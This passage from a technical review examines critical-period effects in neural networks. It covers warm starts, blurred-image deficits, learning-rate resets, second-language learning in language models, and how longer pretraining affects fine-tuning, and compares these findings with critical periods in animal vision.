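They conclude from these results that gradient descent is not enough and that lasting plasticity requires a continual source of randomness. But in their own ImageNet experiments, weight decay alone, which adds no random changes, let performance keep improving for at least 5,000 tasks. Keeping the weights small was therefore enough in this setting, though randomness may be necessary in others.

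### What causes the loss

Shin and colleagues attribute the warm-start gap to memorization. In their model, a network learns a feature only if enough of the images it still misclassifies share it. Otherwise, the network fits those images by memorizing incidental details, such as the grass behind a cow.

Suppose the threshold is 50 images, and a feature appears in 40 of every thousand images. A network trained on the first thousand memorizes those 40. When another thousand arrive, a network trained from scratch on all two thousand has 80 images with the feature, enough to learn it. A network that continues from the earlier training has already fitted the first 40, so only the new 40 produce much gradient, and it memorizes them too. The same happens with every later batch, so this network never learns the feature, even after seeing far more than 50 examples of it.

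This would explain why Igl and colleagues found more damage after early training on a small, correctly labeled set than after early training on wrong labels. Correcting a wrong label makes the memorized answer wrong, so the image produces a large gradient again. If the network memorized an image with the correct label, that image still produces almost no gradient and barely changes the network.

Under this model, a short first phase should also be harmless, because networks tend to learn common features before they memorize. In Shin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the damage began only once accuracy on the first half of the training data passed about 50%. On ImageNet, 30 epochs of early training did no harm, but accuracy declined when the first phase lasted longer than 50 epochs. Others saw harm after a few epochs, which may be compatible with these results, since a network trained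 with Adam could pass 50% accuracy that quickly.

The model is limited because it assumes that an image has no further influence once it is fitted, and it leaves out the size of the weights and training steps. It predicts that the best possible method would only match a fresh start, but DASH did far better than that in plain training.

Berariu and colleagues suggest that the first phase makes later training less noisy. A network soon learns to ignore variation that doesn't help it classify, such as changes in the background. That variation would otherwise add noise to the gradients, and the noise might help training avoid narrow minima that generalize badly. In support of this, a learning rate ten times as large in the second phase, which magnifies the remaining noise, closed much of the gap. But a larger rate would also help a network overwrite memorized details, so the result is consistent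 with both explanations.

Weight growth may contribute by making each step smaller relative to the weights. Lyle and colleagues found that a higher learning rate in the second phase fully closed the gap only if they had also kept the weights from growing during the first phase. However, Lee and colleagues found no consistent relation between test accuracy and weight size, the share of active units, or the diversity of features.

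Inactive units may plausibly cause the failure to fit, but they explain the warm-start gap poorly. Shin and colleagues found no inactive units in their warm-started ResNet-18, even though it generalized worse. In Lyle and colleagues' experiments, networks warm-started on less data could have relatively more inactive units without a large generalization gap.

Joudaki and colleagues describe regions of weight space that gradient descent cannot leave. These regions also match the failure to fit new training data better than they match worse generalization. In their theory, some of the processes that help a network generalize on a fixed dataset also push it towards these regions. For example, compressing the data into a few features discards variation that a later task might need. A warm-started network that reaches nearly perfect training accuracy can still learn new data, but it may have too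 few useful features.

Based on current evidence, the warm-start gap most likely comes from memorization and training steps too small to undo it, while inactive units and lost diversity matter more over long sequences of tasks. The two failures can overlap because large weights slow down both fitting new data and replacing old features.

### When the data change gradually

Most experiments on long sequences of tasks switch abruptly from one task to the next. Liu and Mou found, using random labels, that the abruptness itself does harm. When the labels changed suddenly, a small network's training accuracy on MNIST fell from perfect to chance within 50 tasks. In their comparison of step sizes, moving 2% of the way to the next set of labels at a time kept accuracy almost perfect, while moving halfway at a time only partly prevented the decline.

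Gradual change also preserved generalization. In one experiment, a small language model learned a series of ciphers, each with a rule that it could apply to unseen text. When the rule changed abruptly, the model's test score fell to 20% after 50 tasks. When examples of the new cipher gradually replaced those of the old one, the score stayed high.

Liu and Mou explain this in terms of the loss surface. A sudden change of task can leave the weights in a bad part of the new surface, but if the surface shifts only slightly, gradient descent can follow the valley the weights are in as it moves. They prove that this works when each small change is a slight stretch or rotation of weight space. The proof depends heavily on that assumption, because stretching or rotating the surface moves the bottom of the valley without raising it, so a solution as good as the old one always exists nearby.

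Berariu and colleagues found no such protection for warm starts. They began with half of CIFAR-10 and gradually increased the chance of drawing from the full set, but the gap remained even when the bias towards the first half lasted only a few epochs. The results probably differ because the old labels stay correct in a warm start, so the network can keep the details it memorized however slowly new images are added. In Liu and Mou's experiments, the old labels or rules become wrong, and a gradual change gives the network time to revise what it learned.

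## Whether later training can undo the damage

Achille and colleagues write that a network cannot overcome an early deficit "no matter how much additional training is performed". Their evidence is that networks still did badly when a long period of training on blurred images was followed by 160 epochs on clean ones. But the learning rate fell throughout the main experiments, so the later epochs hardly changed the weights. Testing whether the damage is irreversible requires introducing clean images while the learning rate is still high.

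### What the schedule leaves for clean data

ResNet-18 started at a learning rate of 0.1, which fell by 3% per epoch from the first epoch of blur onwards. If the blur lasts $t_0$ epochs, the learning rates of the next 160 clean epochs add up to

$$\sum_{s=t_0}^{t_0+159} 0.1 \times 0.97^{s} \;\approx\; 3.31 \times 0.97^{t_0}$$

| Blurred epochs | Learning rate when clean training begins | Sum over 160 clean epochs |
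|---|---|---|
| 0 (control) | 0.1 | 3.31 |
| 20 | 0.054 | 1.80 |
| 40 | 0.030 | 0.98 |
| 60 | 0.016 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.0048 | 0.16 |
| 140 | 0.0014 | 0.05 |

After 100 blurred epochs, the learning rates in the clean phase add up to 0.16, compared with 3.17 in the blurred phase and 3.31 in the control run. By this rough measure, the network did 95% of its training on blurred pictures, even though it had more clean epochs than blurred ones.

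The falling learning rate also weakens weight decay, which could otherwise help erase what the network learned from blurred images. With the decay coefficient of 0.0005 used for ResNet-18, weight decay alone would shrink an inherited weight by about 48% over a full 160-epoch run. After 100 blurred epochs, it would shrink the weight by only 3% during the remaining clean training.

The usual comparison networks don't show the effect of this handicap, because they begin training on clean pictures at the full learning rate. A better control would start from random weights and train on clean pictures at the damaged network's rates, from 0.0048 down. It would probably do badly too, because in the experiments on early Fisher information, a learning rate 10 to 30 times too small lowered accuracy by up to nine points without any deficit, and 0.0048 is 21 times smaller than 0.1. Part of the harm attributed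 to blur may therefore come from training at too low a rate.

### Resetting the learning rate

Pawlak repeated the blur experiment with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using the same schedule and 160 clean epochs. For the deficit, Pawlak used a standard pixelation filter, strengthened well beyond its usual maximum to match the original blur. Accuracy was about one percentage point lower than in the original experiment, but longer deficits reduced it in the same way.

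Pawlak then reset the learning rate to 0.1 when the deficit ended and let it decay again, which nearly closed the gap. This comparison is fairer than the original because the clean phase has the same length and learning rates as the control run, and only the starting weights differ. In a second experiment, where the deficit was a warm start on 1,000 clean images (2% of the training set), the reset closed the gap completely.

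For both kinds of deficit, final accuracy was better the higher Pawlak reset the learning rate. Restarting at 0.001 lowered accuracy for networks whose deficit ended at epoch 20 or 40, because their rate would otherwise still have been 0.054 or 0.030. Accuracy rose and fell with the learning rate, which is good evidence that the rate itself affects recovery.

The warm start did more damage than blur under the falling schedule, but the reset repaired that damage more fully, so a large gap under one schedule does not mean the damage is hard to reverse. If a warm-start epoch is one pass through the 1,000 images, it contains only eight updates, compared with 391 for the full set. A hundred such epochs would cut the learning rate to a twentieth after about as many updates as two ordinary epochs. Much of the warm-start gap could then come from the schedule rather than from anything the network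 had learned.

Closing the small gap that remained after blur may take still larger steps. Growing weights can also make the same learning rate less effective. If a normalized layer's weight vector grew to 1.5 times its initial length, returning the learning rate to 0.1 would restore only 44% of the original effective rate. Pawlak's results come from a single preprint with one network and one set of small images, so they don't show how fully a reset would work in larger networks.

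### Damage that overall accuracy can hide

Pawlak's comparison of seventeen corruptions at a moderate strength used the falling schedule without a reset:

| Loss of accuracy | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| None measurable | Brightness, color saturation, spatter |
| Under two points | Gaussian blur, defocus blur, motion blur, zoom blur, fog, frost, snow, impulse noise |
| Over two points | Pixelation, elastic distortion, JPEG compression, glass blur, Gaussian noise, speckle noise |

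With a constant learning rate of 0.001, the mildest corruptions sometimes gave slightly better results than clean training, presumably because they acted as data augmentation. The groups show how much harm each corruption does under one schedule, but not which kinds of harm would remain after a reset.

In another experiment, Pawlak corrupted the pictures of only some classes. When one class was corrupted, the finished network often assigned clean pictures of other classes to it. When five of the ten classes were corrupted, the network confused those five with the other five, in both directions. It did not confuse the classes that had always been clean with one another.

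A likely explanation is that the network learned to use the corruption as a clue to the label, and that clue disappeared when the corruption ended. If only ships are blurred, a network can learn that a lack of fine detail means "ship". If half the classes are blurred, sharpness alone separates the two halves, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn what else distinguishes them.

Overall accuracy can hide such errors. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test pictures in each of its 10 classes. Suppose a network labels 950 ships correctly but mislabels as ships 100 pictures from other classes that it would otherwise have classified correctly. Its overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point, but almost a tenth of its "ship" labels are wrong. Pawlak concludes that a higher learning rate helps less with this kind of damage. However, the published error patterns compare networks with and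 without the deficit, not with and without a reset, so this conclusion needs a more direct test.

### Other tests of recovery

Lyle and colleagues tested whether a higher learning rate could undo the damage from warm starts. They trained networks on 10%, 50% or all of CIFAR-10 for 70 epochs, then on all of it for another 70. When they raised the learning rate again and stopped the weights from growing, final accuracy no longer depended on how much data the first phase had used. The higher rate did not have to coincide with the arrival of the new data. A schedule that rose and fell five times also removed the difference in accuracy, even though the new data arrived halfway through the third cycle.

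Returning to the original learning rate did not always undo the damage. When different layers had different learning rates, some versions needed a higher peak rate in the second phase than in the first. This makes it more plausible that a higher rate could close the gap that remained after Pawlak's reset following blur, though the two experiments used different deficits.

Lyle and colleagues' most direct evidence against a fixed early window comes from a small transformer that learned addition modulo 117, in which totals wrap around after 116, from a fifth of the possible sums. Networks in this setting usually memorize the training sums within about a thousand updates but may take much longer to answer new ones correctly, a delayed success known as grokking. The researchers kept the learning rate too low for grokking, in some runs for several hundred thousand updates, and then raised it.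 The network learned to answer new sums correctly even after the longest delay when the peak rate was 0.01, but not when it was 0.001. The experiment did not involve a data deficit, but it shows that a network can replace memorized solutions long after the start of training.

The learning rate schedule can also affect whether a language model benefits from better data introduced late in training. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes four runs, which tested two schedules, each with and without extra curated text in the last tenth of training. The best run held the rate constant until the curated text was added and then lowered it. With a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate smoothly throughout training, the extra curated text slightly reduced the benchmark score. A cosine schedule running from 0.001 to 0.0001 has fallen to about 0.00012 by the last tenth. The developers suggest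 that this rate was too low for the model to adapt, but they have yet to test that explanation.

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) tests the timing more directly by keeping the order of the data fixed and varying when the learning rate starts to fall. The loss was lowest when the learning rate stayed high after the new data arrived and fell only near the end of training. Large steps let the model learn more from the new data, and the final decay reduces the noise that large steps add.

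This may also explain why recovery was incomplete in an earlier experiment. Berariu and colleagues found that a tenfold higher learning rate in the second phase closed much of the warm-start gap, and suggested that the rest remained because they never lowered the rate again. Pawlak's reset began with a high rate, followed by a long decay.

### Harm without a falling rate

A falling learning rate cannot be the whole explanation, because early deficits also do harm at constant rates. When Achille and colleagues used a constant rate of 0.001, blur still did lasting harm. The damaged network and the control had the same learning rate during clean training, so blurred training had left the damaged network with a worse starting point than random weights.

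The constant learning rate was so low that it adds up to only 0.16 over 160 epochs of clean images, the same total that ResNet-18 has left after 100 epochs of blurred images under the falling schedule. Larger steps might therefore still have repaired the damage. The fully connected network trained on handwritten digits had a higher but still modest constant rate of 0.005.

Berariu and colleagues also found a warm-start gap at constant learning rates with Adam, RMSprop, and gradient descent with and without momentum. Kleinman and colleagues' linear networks had critical periods at constant learning rates too, although in the two-pathway model, large enough steps can restore an even split between the pathways. In the matrix-completion experiments, the harm also disappeared when enough of the matrix's entries were known, so better data can sometimes undo the damage, as a higher learning rate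 does in other experiments.

Raj and colleagues, who defend early blur because it improves robustness, also varied how long it lasted. Lengthening the blurred phase from 5% to 40% of training raised the error on clean pictures to 9.0%, but because the total was fixed at 200 epochs, it also shortened the training that followed. The result shows how much a longer deficit raises error when total training is fixed, but not whether the network could recover with more training.

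### Recovery by overwriting

A network might recover by correcting what it learned during the deficit or by replacing most of it. The evidence from warm starts favors replacement, because the networks that recovered best in Ash and Adams's experiments had kept little of their earlier weights.

Lyle and colleagues measured the replacement more directly by tracking how much the features changed during training. They compared networks whose weights could grow with networks whose weights they kept near their original size. Both received updates of similar size in the second phase, but the features changed more in the networks with restricted weights, and only these networks recovered fully.

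Berariu and colleagues tried replacing parts of a warm-started ResNet-18 with fresh random weights. Resetting only a few layers did not fully close the gap. They had to reset the upper part of the network, and keeping the early layers did not make training faster. The same partial reset might not work after training on blurred images, because blur leaves overly smooth filters in the first layer, which this reset keeps.

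Recovery by overwriting saves a developer little computation. Pawlak's networks recovered over a full 160-epoch schedule, as long as the control needed to train from random weights. The reset shows that the network was not permanently stuck, but starting again from new random weights would have achieved at least as much with the same computation.

Large steps can also do harm. In Lyle and colleagues' experiments with networks learning to play Atari games, repeatedly raising the learning rate improved scores in some games but made training unstable in others. The moves such a network chooses partly determine its training data, so a sudden change can make later data worse. Raising the rate only in the earlier part of training and then keeping it low worked better.

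### When accuracy recovers but traces remain

A network can recover full accuracy and still differ from one that never had the deficit. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, trained speech-recognition networks on one language and then switched them abruptly to another. They left out the usual late decay of the learning rate so that small steps could not preserve the early learning. They also made the switch while the learning rate was still rising from its low initial value, so the network took larger steps on the second language.

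In the main German-to-French comparison, the network that switched languages predicted the next piece of French text from speech with 93.6% accuracy. A network trained only on French for the same total number of updates reached 93.7%. By this measure, starting with German did no lasting harm.

But the two networks still differed in their first four layers. When they processed German speech, the switched network's features were more like those of a German-trained network than the French-only network's were. This similarity fell at first, then levelled off after about 15,000 updates on French. The switched network also relearned German in 14% fewer updates than the French-only one needed to learn it. Exchanging the early layers between the two networks removed much of this advantage.

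Some of the similarity was common to Germanic languages, since networks that started with English showed it too. The faster relearning was more specific to German, because the German-trained network also needed 13% fewer updates than one that had started with English. So large steps were enough to restore accuracy, but they did not erase every effect of early training on the representation.

### What "irreversible" can mean

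Let $A_P(w)$ be a network's final accuracy when it starts from weights $w$ and then follows a later training procedure $P$, which includes the data, the learning-rate schedule, the regularization and the number of updates. The lasting damage from a deficit is then

$$D_P = A_P(w_{\text{random}}) - A_P(w_{\text{deficit}})$$

An experiment can show that $D_P$ is positive for one or several procedures, but the damage is irreversible in an absolute sense only if $D_P$ is positive for every possible procedure. That can't be true of an artificial network, because one possible procedure is to replace all the weights with random ones and start training again. Even without resetting the weights, the damage depends heavily on $P$. For the strong blur in Pawlak's experiment, it is large if the learning rate continues to fall and small if the rate returns to 0.1.

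## Language models and second languages

People who start a second language in childhood usually speak it better eventually than people who start as adults. Late learners tend to keep an accent, and they do worse at judging whether sentences are grammatical. But children can completely lose a first language they stop hearing, while adults who emigrate rarely forget theirs. In 2003 Pallier and colleagues found that Korean-born adoptees in France no longer recognized Korean, though some had lived in Korea for as long as eight years.

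Both facts suggest that the brain becomes less plastic with age, which would make it harder to add a new language and to overwrite an old one. Researchers disagree about the cause. Under innate explanations, plasticity declines on a biological timetable. For example, the brain prunes unused connections most heavily in late childhood and adolescence, and some linguists think that children have a specialized ability to learn grammar that adults lose. Under experiential explanations, learning itself reduces plasticity. Ellis and Lambon Ralph argued in 2000 that a network's units start with intermediate activations, which let the weights change easily. Training pushes the activations towards their extremes, where the weights change little even if the network makes large errors.

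Language models can help test these explanations because they learn without maturing. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) examines the strongest version of each. If critical periods require an innate mechanism, a general-purpose network should not have a critical period. The other explanation, that critical periods follow inevitably from successful learning, would imply that every network that learns a language well has one.

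### Two languages in different orders

The researchers trained two kinds of small transformer from random weights. GPT-2, with 137 million parameters, predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and RoBERTa, with 125 million, fills in hidden ones. The main experiments paired English with German, a related language, or Finnish, an unrelated one. The networks trained for six epochs on 600 million tokens of each language, from film subtitles, books and Wikipedia. There were five schedules:

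| Schedule | Training | Human counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Monolingual | One language, with twice as much text | Monolingual speaker |
| Interleaved | Both languages from the start | Bilingual from birth |
| Sequential | First language, then only the second | Late learner who loses contact with the first language |
| Sequential-interleaved | First language, then both | Late learner who keeps using the first language |
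| Sequential with a penalty | As sequential, but changing the weights raises the loss in the second phase | Late learner with a less plastic brain |

One of the tests was BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs such as "Aaron broke the unicycle" and "Aaron broken the unicycle". A network passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The researchers also measured how well the networks predicted ordinary text and how well they did on language-understanding tasks after fine-tuning. They always tested English, so English was the second language in the experiments on late learning and the first language in the experiments on forgetting.

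The sequential networks learned English as well as the interleaved ones or slightly better, whereas the interleaved networks should have done better if networks learned like people. GPT-2 scored about 75% on BLiMP with either schedule, compared with 50% for guessing and 89% for people. The monolingual networks did best, but they had also seen twice as much English. Extending training to 48 epochs per language delayed English much longer, but the late start still did no harm.

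The networks did not retain their first language as adults do, either. When training switched from English to German or Finnish, they soon forgot almost all their English, even though they had trained on it for 48 epochs. Continuing to train on some English prevented this.

In an earlier study, *Second language acquisition of neural language models* (2023), Oba and colleagues trained models on one language and then on two together, and found that the first stage improved performance in the second language. Constantinescu and colleagues object that this design made the second language easier to learn, because the models saw both languages side by side in the same passage. The 2023 results also suggested that a first language helps more when it is related to the second. When Constantinescu and colleagues tried a wider range of first languages, relatedness made only a small difference to how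 well GPT-2 predicted English, and no consistent difference to its grammar. Starting with Java, a programming language, led to better BLiMP scores than starting with most human languages.

Comparing the sequential and interleaved schedules is not entirely fair, because a sequential network can overwrite its first language while an interleaved one has to maintain both. The sequential-interleaved schedule is a useful check because it starts the second language late but still requires the network to keep the first. RoBERTa did even better with this schedule than with the sequential one, so a late start did not harm it even when it had to keep both languages. GPT-2 did worse with it than with the sequential one, so its result is less clear.

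Constantinescu and colleagues lowered the learning rate steadily during training but restarted it when the second language began, which they acknowledge may have kept the networks artificially plastic. Pawlak's similar reset nearly removed the damage from blur. The restart does make the comparison fairer in one respect, because English gets the same total learning rate in the sequential schedule as in the interleaved one, ignoring the brief warm-up. If the rate had fallen steadily across both languages, the late learners would have had only half as much. The experiment shows that a late start is harmless when the learning rate is high, but it doesn't test a late start at a low rate.

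### A penalty on changing the weights

To imitate a loss of plasticity, the researchers used elastic weight consolidation, a method that Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017 to stop networks from forgetting old tasks. After training on the first language, they estimated the Fisher information of each weight, meaning how strongly a small change in that weight would alter the network's predictions. They then trained on the second language with an extra term in the loss:

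$$L(w) = L_{\text{second}}(w) + \lambda \sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_i^*)^2$$

Here $w_i^*$ is the value of weight $i$ at the end of the first phase, $F_i$ is its Fisher information, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Moving a weight adds a large penalty if the first language depends on it and almost none otherwise.

Suppose the loss on the second language for a single weight is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w - w')^2$, which is lowest at $w'$. The combined loss is then lowest at a fraction $1/(1 + 2\lambda F)$ of the way from the old value to $w'$. With $\lambda = 20$, the strength used for GPT-2, a weight with $F = 0.5$ moves 5% of the way, while a weight with $F = 0.001$ moves 96% of the way.

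With this penalty, the networks showed both human effects. They kept much of their first language, and their second language was clearly worse. Stronger penalties protected the first language more but impaired the second more. Longer training didn't help the second language much. The one-weight example would predict this, because the penalty moves the minimum rather than slowing the approach to it. A higher learning rate should not remove this damage, unlike the damage from blur.

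How closely the first language was related to English also affected the networks' English grammar more clearly under the penalty. Constantinescu and colleagues suggest that the networks without the penalty were plastic enough to learn English grammar whatever they had learned before.

These results are good evidence against the claim that every successful language learner develops a critical period, although a network scoring 75% on BLiMP arguably has not fully learned a language. They are only weak evidence that the human critical period is innate, because other learners, including people, might still lose plasticity through experience. The penalty shows that one cause could produce both human effects, but it was designed to protect old learning, and the researchers chose its strength so that performance in the two languages would be about equal.

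The researchers chose when the penalty began, but what the network had already learned determined which weights it protected, so the penalty does not represent a purely biological timetable either. They also introduced it all at once, so they did not test whether second-language learning gets gradually worse with age.

### A forgotten language that was easier to relearn

Adoptees who appear to have lost their first language may retain part of it. Korean-born adoptees in Sweden and the Netherlands have relearned Korean speech sounds unusually quickly. Plantinga and colleagues used speech-recognition experiments to test whether a network without a biological timetable would do the same.

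In the German-to-French version, the loss of German was tracked by connecting the network's encoder, which processes the audio, to its original German decoder, which produces text. After 4,000 updates on French, accuracy in predicting the next piece of German text had fallen to 25.9%. The decoder reached 25.4% when given the wrong audio, so after the French training it was essentially guessing from the preceding text. This test may exaggerate the loss, because the old decoder cannot use information that the encoder has begun to represent differently. A simple classifier identified German speech sounds better from this encoder's features than from those of a network trained only on French. The advantage was largest in the first four of the encoder's twelve layers.

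The faster relearning, which took 14% fewer updates than in the French-only network, also depended mostly on these layers. The researchers exchanged groups of layers between the two networks. Layers from different networks do not work together directly, so the researchers briefly trained the connecting parts on French while keeping everything else fixed. They then taught both hybrids German. Exchanging the layers responsible for the advantage should shrink the difference between the networks, and exchanging the lowest layers shrank it most. This is stronger evidence than a similarity between features, because the researchers changed the layers and observed the effect on learning.

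The trace that German training left in the early layers did no measurable harm to the network's French. The network reached 80% accuracy after 30% fewer French updates than the French-only network. Part of this advantage may come from the learning rate, which was still low when the French-only network began training but had risen by the time the other network switched to French. Features learned from German speech are apparently useful for French. Training on blurred images also leaves a trace in the early layers, but the filters it produces lack the fine detail that the later task needs.

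On average across several language pairs, early exposure left the strongest trace after about 5,000 to 6,700 updates on the first language and a slightly weaker one after 8,400. Plantinga and colleagues argue that early features persist because later layers come to depend on them, and that experience should be the default explanation for critical-period effects.

However, the language that left the trace always came first. The researchers did not train a network on French, then German for a while, then French again, and such a network might retain just as much German. The experiments therefore show that a forgotten language can leave a lasting trace, but not that early training is especially likely to leave one.

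The disagreement with Constantinescu and colleagues is smaller than it seems. Neither group found that an early first language harmed the second in an unrestricted network, and both found that the first language soon became unusable. Their conclusions differ partly because only Plantinga and colleagues looked for traces of the first language inside the network. Constantinescu and colleagues' text models may have kept traces too. After training on English stopped, the models' scores fell less on tasks that allowed some fine-tuning in English than on BLiMP, which allowed none. Constantinescu and colleagues attribute this to the renewed English training, but retained traces could also have contributed by speeding up relearning.

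### Limiting memory at the start

Another theory is that children learn languages well because their memory is limited. A child who can hold only a few words in mind may learn basic patterns first, while an adult has to deal with whole sentences at once. *Developmentally-plausible Working Memory Shapes a Critical Period for Language Acquisition* (Mita, Yoshida and Oseki, 2025) tested this "less is more" hypothesis with a small GPT-2 trained on five million words of speech to children.

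A transformer gives each earlier word an attention score, which determines how strongly that word influences the next prediction. Mita and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score in proportion to the word's distance. With a penalty of 0.5 per position, a word ten positions back has its weight divided by about 90 relative to an adjacent word of equal relevance. With a penalty of 0.05, the factor is only about 1.6. They started with a strong penalty and reduced it exponentially over ten epochs, then tested the network on sentence pairs like those in BLiMP. They repeated the experiment with text from Wikipedia:

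| Limit on memory | Speech to children | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5% | 54.7% |
| Constant | 56.8% | 54.7% |
| Strong at first, then relaxed | 62.2% | 59.1% |
| Weak at first, then tightened | 56.5% | 52.9% |

In the networks trained on speech to children, relaxing the memory limit during training raised accuracy on grammatical case from 71% to 95%, but accuracy on subject–verb agreement stayed at chance. Accuracy fell from 73% to 43% on sentences that leave out a repeated word, perhaps because these sentences require a longer memory from the start. The comparison with a tightening limit does not isolate the effect of early training, because the network with that limit was presumably tested when its memory was shortest.

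Mita and colleagues interpret the benefit as a reproduction of the human critical period. But they never delayed the language, so they did not test whether a later start would make the network learn it less well. Their result is closer to the claim that newborns' blurry vision helps them learn, since in both cases an early limitation is useful rather than harmful. They caution that the benefit may not carry over to large models.

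### Longer pretraining and later fine-tuning

Developers usually pretrain a language model on a lot of text and then fine-tune it for particular uses. If experience reduces plasticity, longer pretraining might make a model harder to fine-tune. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) tested this with copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, saved at different points in pretraining. The model kept improving throughout pretraining. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion, both at following instructions and on general benchmarks. It performed about as well as a copy pretrained on 1.5 trillion. Models with 7 billion parameters did not show this decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

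The saved copies came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had also trained at lower rates. To remove this difference, the researchers trained small models on between 4 and 128 billion tokens and lowered the rate to zero in every run. When they then added random noise to the weights, the same amount did more damage the longer a model had trained, an effect they call progressive sensitivity. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate similarly did more damage to what the models had learned in pretraining the longer they had trained.

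A two-layer linear network, which learns its largest features first, shows why this can happen. Learning a feature of size $\sigma$ reduces the loss by $\sigma^2$, but it also enlarges the weights that noise can disrupt. In a network of width $d$ with noise of variance $\gamma^2$, the net change in the loss after adding noise is at least

$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma)\,\sigma$$

With $d = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, every feature smaller than 2 makes the disturbed network worse, even though it improves the undisturbed one.

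A lower learning rate during fine-tuning reduces this damage but can also make the model worse at the new task. When Springer and colleagues used the best rate for the new task on each of six datasets, very long pretraining still worsened predictions on the original text in four cases and performance on the new task in two. Much of the problem is therefore forgetting rather than an inability to learn. Adults struggle to learn a new language and rarely forget their old one easily, whereas these models lose old abilities more easily the longer they have trained.

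*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports that, across checkpoints of some language models, longer pretraining made the result of fine-tuning more sensitive to small disturbances. Longer pretraining had the opposite effect in small vision models.

### Learning rate or length of training?

*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026), a direct reply to Springer and colleagues, attributes the extra forgetting mainly to the falling learning rate. Rofin and colleagues measured how much adding noise to the weights changed the predictions of several models. For small noise, this measure is proportional to the trace of the Fisher information matrix. In two models trained at a constant learning rate before a final decay, the measure stayed flat during the constant phase and rose sharply once the rate began to fall. In one of them, SmolLM3-3B, forgetting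 after fine-tuning also increased suddenly at that point.

Rofin and colleagues propose that lower learning rates let pretraining enter more sharply curved regions of the loss surface, where a fine-tuning step of the same size changes the model more. They also found that models fine-tuned at lower rates kept more of their general abilities, even when they fitted the new data equally well. They acknowledge that the link between pretraining schedule and curvature is correlational. Developers also sometimes introduce different data in the final phase of pretraining, which could contribute.

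This may not explain the controlled experiments by Springer and colleagues, where every run ended at a learning rate of zero. But the longer runs made more updates at low rates, so the experiments do not fully separate the effect of the schedule from that of training length.

Changing the learning-rate schedule in pretraining affects fine-tuning. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) compared a constant learning rate with several decaying schedules and searched for the best fine-tuning rate for each model. The constant rate gave a worse pretraining loss but better results after fine-tuning, by 0.3 points for a 1-billion-parameter model and 1.1 points for an 8-billion-parameter model. The advantage persisted when they pretrained on 2 trillion tokens. Han and colleagues found a similar trade-off with stronger weight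 decay.

The length of training can also matter when the learning rate does not decay. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, repeatedly cycled models through eight languages, training on 5 billion tokens of one language at a time. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measured how quickly it learned. They restarted the optimizer with a short warm-up for every language and otherwise kept the learning rate constant.

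At first, more training helped most of the models learn Vietnamese, but eventually it slowed all of them down. The decline began after the first cycle in models with 5 and 12 million parameters (not counting word embeddings) and after the seventh in one with 83 million. Three small models that trained on a constant mixture of the eight languages also declined, so abrupt switches between languages were not necessary to cause it. Growing weights and inactive units often accompanied the decline, but neither matched it consistently.

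For a model with $P$ parameters, the researchers estimate that the decline begins after

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5}\,P^{0.8269}$$

language blocks of 5 billion tokens. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of only about 1.8. The formula gives 1.8 trillion tokens for a billion parameters and about 9 trillion for 7 billion, which is compatible with the results of Springer and colleagues. But the largest model in the experiment had only 314 million parameters, and slower learning is not the same failure as greater forgetting, so the agreement could be a coincidence.

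These figures may also help explain why Constantinescu and colleagues found no harm from a late second language. Their GPT-2 has about 85 million parameters without its word embeddings, so it is close in size to the 83-million-parameter model, which began to decline after about 280 billion tokens. Their longest first-language phase was 48 passes through 600 million tokens, or about 29 billion tokens in total. After that many tokens, earlier training was still helping the 83-million-parameter model learn Vietnamese.

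## How far the comparison with animal brains holds

Achille and colleagues compared most of their results with findings in animals, and later papers on networks with two inputs added more comparisons. Some of these parallels are close, but others are little more than two curves with a similar shape.

### Sensitivity, darkness and inverted vision

The most prominent parallel is the sensitivity curve. Achille and colleagues measured how much damage forty epochs of blurred images did when the blur began at different points in training. They compared the results with a 1980 experiment in which Olson and Freeman closed one eye of kittens for 10 to 12 days at different ages, then counted the cortical cells that had stopped responding to that eye. Both curves rise to an early peak and then fall. But the kittens could see no shapes through the closed eye, while the network still received a blurred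 version of every image. Achille and colleagues used eye-closure data because there was too little data on cataracts in animals to draw a reliable curve.

An epoch has no fixed equivalent in days, so only the shapes of the two curves can match. The formula fitted to the animal data has four adjustable constants, so it could fit almost any curve that rises and falls once. The network's curve ends low partly because the learning rate had fallen by then. Still, the comparison shows that both systems are most vulnerable while they are improving quickly.

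Raising an animal in the dark can lengthen its critical period and make the effects of deprivation milder. Achille and colleagues compare this with training a network on pure noise, which did less lasting damage than blur and had a longer critical period. Noise is a reasonable stand-in for darkness because light receptors have some background activity even in the dark. But a longer critical period means something different in each case. Abnormal vision can still affect a dark-reared animal at an age when it normally would not, while a network can train on noise for longer before the noise does much harm. A closer test would train a network on noise first and then apply blur at different times to see whether the noise had postponed the vulnerable epochs.

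Adults adapt rapidly when an optical device turns their view upside down, and networks recover quickly from training on inverted pictures. Although the network sees the inverted pictures first, after 100 epochs it is in much the same position as an adult whose view has just turned over, because both have learned one orientation and must adapt to the other. The main difference is that the network adapts by training on labeled pictures.

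### Synapses and Fisher information

In the visual cortex of macaques, the density of synapses (connections between nerve cells) rises rapidly in early life and then declines as the brain prunes them. Achille and colleagues compare this with the rise and fall of Fisher information. This is one of the weaker parallels, because pruning physically removes a synapse, whereas the trace of the Fisher information matrix can fall just because the network's predictions become more confident.

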